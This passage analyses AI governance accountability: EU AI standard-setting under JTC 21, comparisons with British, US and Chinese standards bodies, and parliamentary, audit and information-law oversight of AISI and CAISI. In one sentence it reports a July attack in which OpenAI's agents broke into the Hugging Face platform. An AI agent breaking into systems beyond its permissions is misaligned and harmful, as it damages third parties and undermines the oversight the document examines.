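CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own in January 2025. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles, added others whom members had described as taking part, and found a few more through conference biographies. Of the 143 people it identified, 55% worked for companies (54) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list, while most European companies had one.

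The list is incomplete, and the researchers could not confirm every name. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts took part. If the true number was 200, the share from companies and consultancies would be between 39% (if everyone missing came from outside business) and 68% (if everyone missing came from business). Consultants may be more likely than civil servants to mention the committee online, because they can win clients by advertising their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to suspect a bias of this kind, which seems too confident.

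JTC 21's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of participants. CEN and CENELEC did not mention the count in their later statement to the Ombudsman, which was annexed to the Commission's reply. They described the committee's website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers as efforts beyond what was customary for other standards.

The Commission has given two different accounts of who takes part in standard-setting. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still supplied most participants, and defended this by saying that standards are highly technical. A year later it cited a survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had started in March 2025. In that survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The Commission did not give the number of responses or the size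 of each category, and the results are on a platform that requires a login.

The survey and the count may differ less than they appear to. If self-employed consultants described themselves as independents, the survey would have counted them outside business. In Corporate Europe Observatory's own figures, everyone except company employees makes up 62%. Whether business has a majority could therefore depend on how one classifies the consultants, who don't have to disclose their clients.

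Even the European Commission can't check who employs the experts in JTC 21. Seven of its officials are registered as observers, but the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called transparency a key principle and noted that it is part of CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct. Under the same code, participants who use unminuted information from a meeting may not reveal the other attendees' identities or employers without consent.

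The make-up of the national committees matters more for the final decision, because national bodies cast the votes. Some of these bodies publish lists of their members, so this part of Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence is stronger than the LinkedIn search. Industry held more than half the seats on the French committee and 30 of 52 on the Dutch one. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

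A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has an office. One expert described hearing people from seven countries voice similar views, then discovering that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the position her national committee agreed on, so she can't simply vote for her employer, but she has some influence over that position and how firmly she argues for it.

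There are good reasons to include companies in standards work, since they know how developers build these systems and will have to apply the standards. The history of EN 18286 also suggests that large American companies don't always get their way. If the anonymous committee member is right, they wanted ISO/IEC 42001 but didn't get it, in a working group that a small-business association convened. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* credits ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, with contributing from the beginning.

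Leaving value judgements to such a committee is harder to justify. Experts can agree on how to measure a difference in error rates between men and women, but deciding how large a difference the law should tolerate is a political choice. *Standardised bias?*, an article in Internet Policy Review, describes a dilemma that some commentators see. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, but if they wait for people with opposing interests to agree, agreement may never come.

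### The shortcut of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the standards were well behind schedule. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and CEN and CENELEC expected the first standards in the second half of 2026. A 2025 presentation to the Council of the European Union attributed the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Wider participation, which critics had asked for, apparently contributed to the delay.

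On 30 September the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, postponed any new AI project that the Commission had not requested. In mid-October they asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and decided that a standard could skip the formal vote if national bodies had supported it at the enquiry.

Leaders of several AI standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They objected to handpicked experts finishing texts that whole working groups had spent years on. The law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025) that the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias. Value judgements matter most on these subjects, so leaving them to a small group is hardest to defend.

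In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary. They promised that the small group would consist of people already active in the work, that the working groups would see each draft for final comments, and that the public enquiry would stay open to everyone. ETUC reported that JTC 21's chair had taken the experts' concerns into account in a plan for carrying out the decision.

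Skipping the vote can delay changes made in response to comments. Normally the experts revise a draft in response to comments from the enquiry, and the national bodies then vote on the revised text. Under the shortcut, the experts would not deal with the comments until the next version of the standard. This matters to ETUC and ANEC, which have no vote and depend on their comments to influence the text. Companies could rely on the first version for years before a corrected one appeared.

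EN 18286 is a poor test of these measures. Its working group had already agreed on a draft without using a small drafting group, and iTeh's standards catalogue lists a formal vote that closed on 11 June 2026, which suggests that the national bodies did vote on the final text.

The other standards were still late in the second half of 2026. A list on the Luxembourg government's Portail Qualité shows EN 18286 as published, but the standard on risk management and the first part of the trustworthiness framework as drafts. EU legislators had postponed the high-risk rules to allow time for the standards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The rules for uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products from August 2028. Job applicants will therefore wait 16 months longer for the law's protection because private committees missed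 their deadline.

### What the EU Court of Justice changed

The first of two important judgments arose from a lawsuit by an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, against a supplier of rock fill. Pyrite in the fill under a Dublin youth centre had swollen and damaged the building. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such material, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret a text that CEN had written.

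In *James Elliott* (C-613/14, 2016), the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret a harmonised standard because such a standard forms part of EU law. A private body had written the text, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published a reference to the standard, which had legal effects. The Court did not make the standard binding in private contracts, so the Irish courts still had to decide the builder's claim under Irish law.

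The judgment made it harder for the Commission to treat standards as the work of others. The Commission now cites standards in the legislative series of the Official Journal instead of the series for notices, and has written guidance for the officials who check them. It told the Ombudsman that it had also developed a handbook on standardisation after the judgment, though the edition it cited dates from 2015.

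The Commission has also become more willing to accept responsibility. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the technical content of standards. When the Ombudsman raised the *James Elliott* judgment, the Commission said it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. It still says it may not interfere in technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements.

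The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P, 2024), concerned access to standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright and the commercial interests of the standards bodies. The Court annulled the refusal. It held that because people must be able to read the law, there is an overriding public interest in disclosing standards that form part of it.

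EN 18286 should fall under that ruling since its citation in October 2026, so a small firm or a trade union can ask the Commission for a copy, but by then it is too late to influence the text. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts or meeting minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would damage CEN and CENELEC's business. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants.

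Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objects that those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't explain why experts shouldn't have to name their employers, or consultants their clients. On disclosure, the Commission replied only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to secure more openness from the organisations that write the standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

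### Standards bodies in Britain, the United States and China

BSI, Britain's standards body, is also private, but its link to the state is older and more formal than CEN's. It has had a royal charter since 1929, and the government recognises it as the national standards body under a memorandum of understanding. Ministers don't appoint its chief executive. They could withdraw the recognition, but BSI would be difficult to replace because it holds Britain's seat in ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC.

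BSI earns most of its income from commercial services such as certification and training. One part of the organisation can therefore help write a standard while another sells certificates to companies that follow it. BSI publishes the membership of its AI committee, so outsiders can see how few members come from civil society. British ministers can "designate" a standard so that it gives a presumption of conformity with British product law, much as a citation does in the EU. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a British company would mainly use EN 18286 to sell in Europe.

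In the United States, the public agency NIST, which also houses CAISI, writes AI guidance itself. For its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, NIST issued a request for information, a concept paper and two drafts, and held public workshops. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations and put them online with the commenters' names. Because the framework is also free to read, anyone can compare what Microsoft or a civil liberties group asked for with what NIST wrote. This comparison is impossible for JTC 21's standards.

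NIST takes comments but decides on the final text without a vote. Large companies can still afford to send longer and better comments. NIST also answers to the president's administration, which in July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Commenters could only object to this change, whereas a national body in CEN could have voted against it.

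The framework is voluntary, but other laws can give it legal effect. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company accused of certain violations can defend itself by showing that it substantially complied with NIST's guidance on generative AI. This resembles the European presumption, except that a state legislature chose to rely on a federal document it did not request and can't amend.

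China's TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, works under state direction. The government's standards administration set it up, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, oversees its work. Chinese and some foreign technology companies take part in its working groups.

In October 2023 TC260 gave the public two weeks to comment on draft security requirements for generative AI services, and issued the final text in February 2024. Among other requirements, developers must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Unacceptable content includes threats to state power as well as discrimination and violations of privacy.

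The text was formally only a technical document, and the national standard developed from it in 2025 is only recommended. However, a company must register a public chatbot with the regulator before launching it, and officials judge the application against these requirements. A developer who considers the 90% threshold unreasonable can object in a working group, but the regulator that oversees the committee also decides whether her product may launch.

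## Can legislatures and public auditors make these bodies answer?

Parliament and Congress approve the money that AISI and CAISI spend, and their committees can publicly question the people in charge. Each legislature also has an auditor with a legal right to read official documents. The law backs some of these powers, but in Britain many work only because ministers and officials usually cooperate.

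### What can a legislature compel?

A select committee is a group of MPs who follow one department or subject. Most select committees can order people to attend and hand over documents, but they nearly always start with an invitation. In September 2026, a committee invited four technology companies and asked them to confirm by 29 September, although LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* opens by reporting that MPs had "summoned" them.

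The Commons can do little to someone who ignores a formal order. Dominic Cummings, the director of Vote Leave, refused to give evidence to a committee in 2018. The Commons admonished him in April 2019, and that July he became the prime minister's chief adviser.

Civil servants are easier to bring to a hearing but less free to speak. Under government guidance known as the Osmotherly Rules, they give evidence on behalf of ministers, who can decide which official to send. AISI's director is a civil servant, so he can describe a test to MPs but isn't supposed to tell them he thinks his minister's policy is wrong.

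| Tool | British Parliament | US Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Committees can order most people to attend, but ministers by convention decide which officials speak for them | Committees can subpoena officials, though the administration may claim executive privilege or fight the subpoena in court |
| Questions and letters | Ministers answer by convention, and a committee's deadline has no legal force | Agencies usually reply, and a committee can follow up with a subpoena |
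| Budgets | MPs approve each department's budget but can't increase it, and have not refused one for about a century | Congress writes amounts and conditions into law, and officials may not spend more |
| Audit | The National Audit Office (NAO) has a legal right to departments' documents | The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has a legal right to agencies' records, and most departments also have an inspector general |

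Congress is stronger on paper, but a committee's majority normally controls its subpoenas. In 2026 the president's party had the majority in both chambers.

### AISI and the Business and Trade Committee

On 8 July 2026 three ministers, including Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, called them the inquiry's "final panel", according to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). AISI was not on the panel, and the committee asked to meet it that same month.

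Byrne has given the only public account of what happened next. On 7 September he wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that the request had gone unconfirmed until that week (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He said AISI had then proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. He wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" and described AISI's evidence as central to finishing the inquiry. He asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September, and sent a copy of the letter to Narayan.

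AISI may have had an innocent reason for the delay. Between the request and the letter, a new prime minister took office, AISI's parent department ceased to exist, and AISI changed its director. Its staff may not have known which minister had to approve the meeting. The choice of date may have been a mistake, or a way to look cooperative without meeting anyone. It is also a little odd that Byrne considered AISI's evidence central when he had already held the final panel without it.

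The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and also handles secret material, answered a committee faster than AISI did. The Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026) records a letter about frontier AI models dated 25 June. The centre replied three weeks later, on 16 July (National Cyber Security Centre, 2026). Answering a letter is easier than arranging a meeting, and the centre did not have to cope with losing its parent department. Still, AISI could have sent the committee a short note explaining the delay.

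By 22 September the committee had taken the new business department's name, becoming the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It announced in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) that it had invited AISI to a public session on 13 October. AISI appeared about three months after the first request and before MPs published *Guardrails for growth* in November. It is unclear whether AISI also met the committee before the session.

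The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee first questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. It questioned AISI and senior officials last (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). This order was sensible because each panel had to respond to what MPs had just heard, so the companies could not present their safety policies without being asked why their former staff had left.

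The hearing did fairly well on the first test, whether the forum learned anything, though mostly thanks to the companies. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The committee also compared the companies' evidence and found that they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, the Society for Computers & Law (SCL) reports. De Zoete's confirmation that AISI can't block a release was less informative, since the government had said so in 2023.

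MPs also got an explanation of the voluntary system from the officials who run it. Whether anyone explained the summer's delay is less clear.

It is harder to say what changed. AISI appeared before the committee five weeks after Byrne's public complaint, which suggests that the complaint helped. But by October former employees were warning about AI in public and the White House had asked companies to delay AISI's access to new models. AISI would therefore have found it hard to stay away anyway. The committee used the evidence to call for new legislation, which only the government can realistically get through Parliament.

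### Which committee is responsible for AISI?

Until July 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was clearly responsible for scrutinising DSIT and its associated public bodies. Its remit covered their spending, administration and policy, as set out in its *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024).

Even then, ministers sometimes told the committee about decisions after making them. The technology secretary announced AISI's change of name at a conference in Munich and wrote to the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, ten days later to explain it (Kyle, 2025).

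When the government broke up DSIT, Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had to ask where its teams were going. The committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026) records her letter of 3 August to the three departments taking over DSIT's work. Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) reports that the press had published a list of which teams were going where, but ministers had not confirmed it. Onwurah asked whether the list was accurate, when the teams would finish moving, and when ministers would learn their exact responsibilities, and she requested replies by 21 August. She had received assurances that her committee's work would continue.

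AISI is now in the Cabinet Office, which the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally scrutinises. But Narayan, the minister for AI, also belongs to the new business department, so Byrne's committee has a reason to question him. Onwurah's committee knows AISI best, and its remit also covers the use of scientific evidence in every department. It is unclear whether the Commons has formally assigned AISI to any of these committees.

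In practice Byrne's committee took the lead in autumn 2026, and the day after the October hearing it opened a long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance. Interest from several committees has some benefit, since AISI can't rely on one friendly chair. The risk is that they all want to discuss dangerous models and none does the routine work. A committee with clear responsibility for AISI would be expected to review its budget every year, ask why it spent more or less than planned, and check what had happened to earlier recommendations.

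The split also affects correspondence. In a letter of 4 September published by the House of Commons, Onwurah wrote to Narayan about both Matt Clifford's position at ARIA and the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. She asked Narayan how the attack affected Britain's AI safety policy, whether companies had to report such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

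McDonald, the science minister, answered the questions about Clifford by her deadline, but left the ones about AI safety for Narayan to answer separately. By then Clifford had resigned, after both pressure from committees and critical press coverage, so the resignation can't be attributed to either alone. It is unclear when, or how fully, Narayan replied.

### What ministers' written answers reveal

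Any MP or member of the House of Lords can put a written question to a minister, and the answer is public. This is quicker than a hearing, but the member can't interrupt when the minister avoids the point.

On 18 March 2026 a member asked how AISI systematically receives information about incidents involving autonomous AI in critical national infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Nine days later Narayan replied, in an answer reproduced by Westminster Brief, that AISI's close work with companies "enables information-sharing", that its tests had found many weaknesses for developers to fix, and that its Alignment Project was funding research. None of these is a system for reporting incidents in critical infrastructure.

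A careful reader would conclude that no such system existed, but Narayan did not say so or explain why. In November the business committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in British policy. MPs would have learned this eight months earlier if Narayan had answered plainly in March.

Written answers can also give figures that are hard to use. In October 2025 a member asked the government to assess how compulsory testing before release would affect the risk to the public. In his reply, also in Westminster Brief, Narayan said AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023. DSIT gave the same figure, "more than 30", in its annual report the following July. AISI had presumably tested more models in between, but MPs could not tell how many.

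The list that the science committee requested in 2024 would have been more useful. The committee asked for the models tested, a summary of the results and the changes made, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. MPs could have used it to see which companies were cooperating and whether they acted on what the institute told them.

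The committee published this request on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election, so its members had no chance to question ministers about the reply. AISI has since published results for several named models, including Mythos, but it might have done that anyway as its staff and access grew. It has given a total of more than 30 models, but not the list the committee wanted.

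De Zoete's September 2026 letter about Mythos 5.1 shows that a written reply can be more informative. It gave MPs the new information that Anthropic had excluded every foreign organisation, but did not explain why.

### The prime minister reads out AISI's warning

The Liaison Committee, made up of the select committee chairs, questions the prime minister. At his first appearance, on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham read out parts of a letter that AISI had sent him the weekend before. AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he also announced a new Cabinet committee to oversee the government's work on AI.

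This appears to pass all three tests. MPs heard a previously private warning, the prime minister explained his view of it, and the government announced a change the same day. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, AISI published the full letter that afternoon at Burnham's request.

But Burnham read the letter out by choice, not because the MPs forced him to, and it supported his plan to make AI safety the main subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. A letter from AISI criticising the plan would have been a much harder test, and he could have kept it private. The new Cabinet committee may not help Parliament either, because Burnham will chair it and governments normally keep Cabinet committees' papers confidential.

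The hearing may still have had some effect, since a prime minister who knows the chairs will question him has to decide beforehand what to say about AI. Bovens describes this kind of anticipation, but only Burnham and his advisers could say whether it happened here.

### What could auditors find out?

The NAO is independent of the government, and its head is an officer of the House of Commons. It audits departments' annual accounts, so AISI's spending has always been part of an audited total.

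Parliament can learn little about AISI from a clean audit opinion on DSIT's accounts. An auditor looks for errors large enough to mislead a reader of the accounts as a whole, and for a government department the threshold is often about 1% of spending. For DSIT in 2025/26 that would be about £155 million, more than twice AISI's entire planned budget. The auditor also checks that the department spent the money on what Parliament approved, but there could still be serious waste at AISI within those approved purposes.

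A value-for-money study would be much more informative. By law the NAO can examine whether a public body uses its resources economically, efficiently and effectively, but it can't question the merits of government policy aims, so it could not say that Britain should have no AI institute. It could find out what each evaluation costs, whether warnings reach other departments in time to be useful, and whether companies fix the weaknesses that AISI reports. Its staff could read the access agreements, which are not public. It is unclear whether the NAO has done such a study of AISI.

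The NAO's reports normally go to the Commons Public Accounts Committee, which questions the most senior official in the department concerned. The committee is unusually persistent. It published a report on the government's use of AI in March 2025, and 16 months later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) still had to account for its progress on one of the recommendations, in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026). The government had abolished DSIT by the time the committee published the letter on 3 September.

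AISI would find it harder to wait out an NAO recommendation than a single hearing. If the NAO recommended that AISI record what companies do with its findings, officials would have to report on the recommendation for a year or more, even after MPs and newspapers had moved on.

### Congress and NIST's research awards

The House Science Committee objected to the American institute's plan to fund outside research almost as soon as the government had announced it. In December 2023 the committee's Republican and Democratic leaders wrote to Laurie Locascio, then the director of NIST, which intended to pay outside organisations for AI safety research through the new institute. They had seen no public competition for the money and no explanation of how NIST would choose the recipients.

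They also had doubts about the research field, arguing that its findings often rested on other work from the same community and lacked criticism from outside experts. They wanted anyone who received the money to meet the same scientific standards as other federally funded researchers, but they did not ask NIST to drop the research.

NIST responded publicly that it had made no funding decisions and was considering a competitive process, but it gave only a brief explanation. The committee already knew the outline of the plan, so its letter mainly informed everyone else. The letter may have prevented an award without competition, though NIST may not have decided to make one.

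The committee's objection was well timed because NIST had not yet spent the money. An auditor who found an unfair award two years later could criticise it, but the researchers would already have had their grants. Under Bovens's definition, objecting to a decision before it is made is closer to control than to accountability.

### What the budget can and can't do

Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in its spending law for 2024. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press article published by WSOC-TV, reports that the allocation was still about that size in November 2026. By then the administration had renamed the institute twice and rewritten its mission, so Congress had kept control of the budget without deciding what the money was for.

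Congress could use conditions in a spending law to require CAISI to publish a list of its evaluations, or to hold back some of the Commerce Department's money until the department explained why CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. Cutting CAISI's own budget would be a poor punishment, because it would deprive the testers of computers and colleagues without penalizing the officials who had stopped them from publishing.

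### Who oversaw CAISI in 2026?

*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, by the time it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that CAISI could look for dangerous abilities. The agreements allow tests in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part.

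NIST said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House's AI Action Plan. Outsiders knew the terms had changed, but not how. A congressional committee could ask to see the old and new terms, and could hear about classified tests in a closed session.

NIST also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that advises on how to measure AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium grew to about 280 members, but that NIST has not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. In 2026 NIST renamed the consortium, changed its scope and invited new members on a first-come, first-served basis. Congress would not need classified briefings to look into the consortium's work, since its meeting records are unlikely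 to contain much secret information.

In September, organisations from the left and the right asked the administration to publish its AI security framework, which it had kept private. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) quotes their letter, which complained of "a lack of accountability". The groups had no power to compel publication, but a congressional committee could have subpoenaed the framework if its majority had been willing to confront a president of its own party.

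The Senate doesn't confirm CAISI's director, so neither Collin Burns nor Chris Fall had to answer senators' questions before taking the job. Arvind Raman did face the Senate, but only as the nominee to run NIST.

Congress would still have some oversight of three senior CAISI officials after their reported move to the White House. Their new superiors, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, both hold Senate-confirmed posts, and Kratsios had already testified about CAISI in July. A president's personal advisers, by contrast, often refuse to testify.

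The move could do more damage to auditing. The Commerce Department has an inspector general who can examine NIST, but the White House doesn't have one. If White House officials started instructing CAISI, the inspector general could see what CAISI did but might have trouble finding out who had ordered it.

The GAO can cross that boundary more easily because its remit covers the whole federal government. It could ask for the records behind the June decision to stop publication and sue if an agency refused, although the president can block such a lawsuit in some circumstances. The GAO also gives requests from a committee's senior minority member the same priority as requests from the chair, so the opposition could start an investigation without winning a vote. It is unclear whether the GAO or the inspector general has examined CAISI.

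## What can the public obtain through information laws, ombudsmen and courts?

Anyone can ask the British or American government for documents, and Australia and the EU have similar laws. A member of the public can't subpoena an official or send auditors into an institute. People can also complain to an ombudsman or go to court, but an ombudsman needs evidence of poor administration, and a court usually needs a decision it can overturn.

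### How a request reaches AISI

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to public authorities, and AISI is only part of one. While DSIT existed, its officials therefore searched AISI's files and signed the replies to requests. That duty moved to the Cabinet Office along with AISI. The page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* records that ministers split DSIT's work among three departments, so older papers may be harder to find.

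Requesters don't have to give a reason. The department normally has 20 working days to release the information or name an exemption. It can refuse if finding the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time, or if the request is too burdensome in other ways. DSIT (2025) refused a request for four ministers' chatbot prompts on the second ground.

| Exemption | What it could cover at AISI | Can the public interest override it? |
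|---|---|---|
| Security bodies (section 23) | Anything that GCHQ supplied or that relates to it | No |
| National security (section 24) | Methods for getting dangerous answers from a model | Yes |
| Policy and frank advice (sections 35 and 36) | Advice to ministers on AI law | Yes |
| Personal data (section 40) | Names of junior staff, the value of an adviser's shares | Officials weigh privacy against the requester's legitimate interest |
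| Information given in confidence (section 41) | Technical details that a company supplied | Only within the law of confidence |
| Commercial interests (section 43) | Plans for an unreleased product | Yes |

Access agreements may be easier to obtain than the companies expect. Section 41 protects information that an authority obtained from somebody else, which usually excludes the agreed terms of a contract because both sides produced them. A tribunal made this point in 2006 about Derry council's agreement with the airline Ryanair. The Cabinet Office would probably have to use the exemptions for commercial interests or national security to withhold the clause on delaying reports, and would then have to weigh the public interest in releasing it.

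A requester who is refused can ask the department to reconsider, then complain free of charge to the Information Commissioner, who can order disclosure. Either side can appeal to a tribunal. The process takes time, and cases reaching the Commissioner have risen by over 30 per cent since April 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Information Commissioner's Office* (2026).

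### What requesters have obtained

In September 2024 AISI announced an invitation-only conference in San Francisco. The next day someone asked DSIT who was invited and how it had chosen them. DSIT replied within a week in *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), but withheld the guests' names as personal data and left out their organisations. Nine days after the requester pointed out the omission, DSIT listed more than 40 organisations in *Participation in the conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024), including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the EU AI Office and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

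Another request that month concerned the investor Saul Klein and Matt Clifford, who was later the subject of the dispute at ARIA. The requester described both as shareholders in Faculty Science, an AI company. Clifford had sat on AISI's advisory board since November 2023, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*. DSIT published that declaration the day it answered the request and was still updating it in February 2025.

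The reply, DSIT's *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024), classes the declaration as withheld because it was already public by then. DSIT also released Clifford's terms of appointment for a separate review of AI policy, which set out how he should handle conflicts of interest. The public can see which interests he had, but DSIT withheld the value of his shareholdings. DSIT had not counted the conflicts it found.

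This request achieved more than many parliamentary questions. It made a new document public, and the department kept it up to date. But lists of guests and shareholdings are fairly easy to release.

Unpublished test results are harder to obtain. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it can't publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release, and the minister declined to give "a running commentary", in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament.

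Rulings on other government AI projects suggest how the Commissioner would treat a refusal by AISI to release information. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), he let the Home Office withhold its evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum applications, on grounds of policy advice and confidentiality. AISI could make the same arguments. He also backed AISI's department in ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025). That case concerned ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment by Amazon Web Services, which also contributes to AISI's Alignment Project.

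A complaint can lead to the release of some material even when the Commissioner rejects it. In the case described in ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025), which concerned the 2024 general election, DSIT released material during the investigation that it had first withheld on national security grounds. Requests for simple lists also have better prospects than requests for whole reports. For example, the Commissioner ordered the Department for Work and Pensions to release a list of AI tools that it planned to put on a public register (ICO, 2025).

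Edward Williams asked the Home Office for reports by its Extremism Analysis Unit, and it refused to give him even their titles. He complained to the Information Commissioner in January 2025 and appealed to the tribunal that August, according to the judgment in *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor* (National Archives). He won on the titles of 26 reports and lost on everything else, according to Open Court Data. He gained little, since the Home Office had already sent him those titles in 2019. But someone could use the same argument to request the titles of AISI's unpublished reports, which would at least show how much it withholds.

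Some authorities prefer not to say whether they hold the requested information. SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025) describes how the tax authority first confirmed that it held information about its use of language models, then decided that it should have refused to confirm or deny this. The tribunal ruled against the authority. AISI might also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information about an unannounced model, and it would have a better reason, because confirming this could reveal that the model exists.

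### Requests to NIST and the Commerce Department

Requests about CAISI go to NIST under the US Freedom of Information Act. The main exemptions resemble the British ones, but the United States has no commissioner who can order an agency to release a document. A requester whose request is refused appeals within the agency and then has to sue. A 2019 Supreme Court ruling also made it easier for agencies to withhold commercial information, because they no longer need to show that release would cause a company substantial competitive harm.

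Requesters have asked for the kind of material that Congress could have demanded. Feathers (2024), in *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, sought the minutes of the consortium of companies and universities that advises NIST. The public-records site MuckRock lists his request as completed, but NIST has not published the minutes. Holmes (2024), in *AI disclosures*, sought the reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to make about very large models. An answer was due in August 2024, but the request had no estimated completion date.

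In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked for messages between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained words such as "misinformation". It is unclear what the group received. An institute's political opponents can use information laws, as can neutral researchers, and staff who expect hostile readers may put less in writing.

Delay can make the right to information almost useless. Public Citizen's *American Economic Liberties Project v. Department of Commerce* describes a September 2025 request for seven months of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's schedule. The department expected to finish responding in June 2028, and the requester sued. On that timetable, voters would not learn whom the secretary had met until near the end of the president's term.

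The campaign group Protect Democracy sued much faster over the government's actions on frontier models. In August 2026 it sent requests to the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and two White House offices, according to a declaration it filed (Protect Democracy, 2026). It sued on 1 September, a few days before the ordinary deadline (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The group had asked for urgent treatment, and agencies must decide within ten days whether to grant it.

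Senior CAISI officials were reportedly going to answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross at the White House. Both men's offices have addresses for requests under the Freedom of Information Act, so the move would not automatically exempt CAISI's work from the Act. But the Act doesn't cover the president's closest advisers. If they gave instructions by telephone, NIST might have no records to release.

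### ARIA's exclusion from the Act

A government can easily remove the right to request information altogether, as Britain did with ARIA. The British Freedom of Information Act covers only listed public authorities, and ministers left ARIA off the list when they created the agency. They argued in 2021 that a small body funding risky research should not spend its time answering requests, which would make it slower and more cautious.

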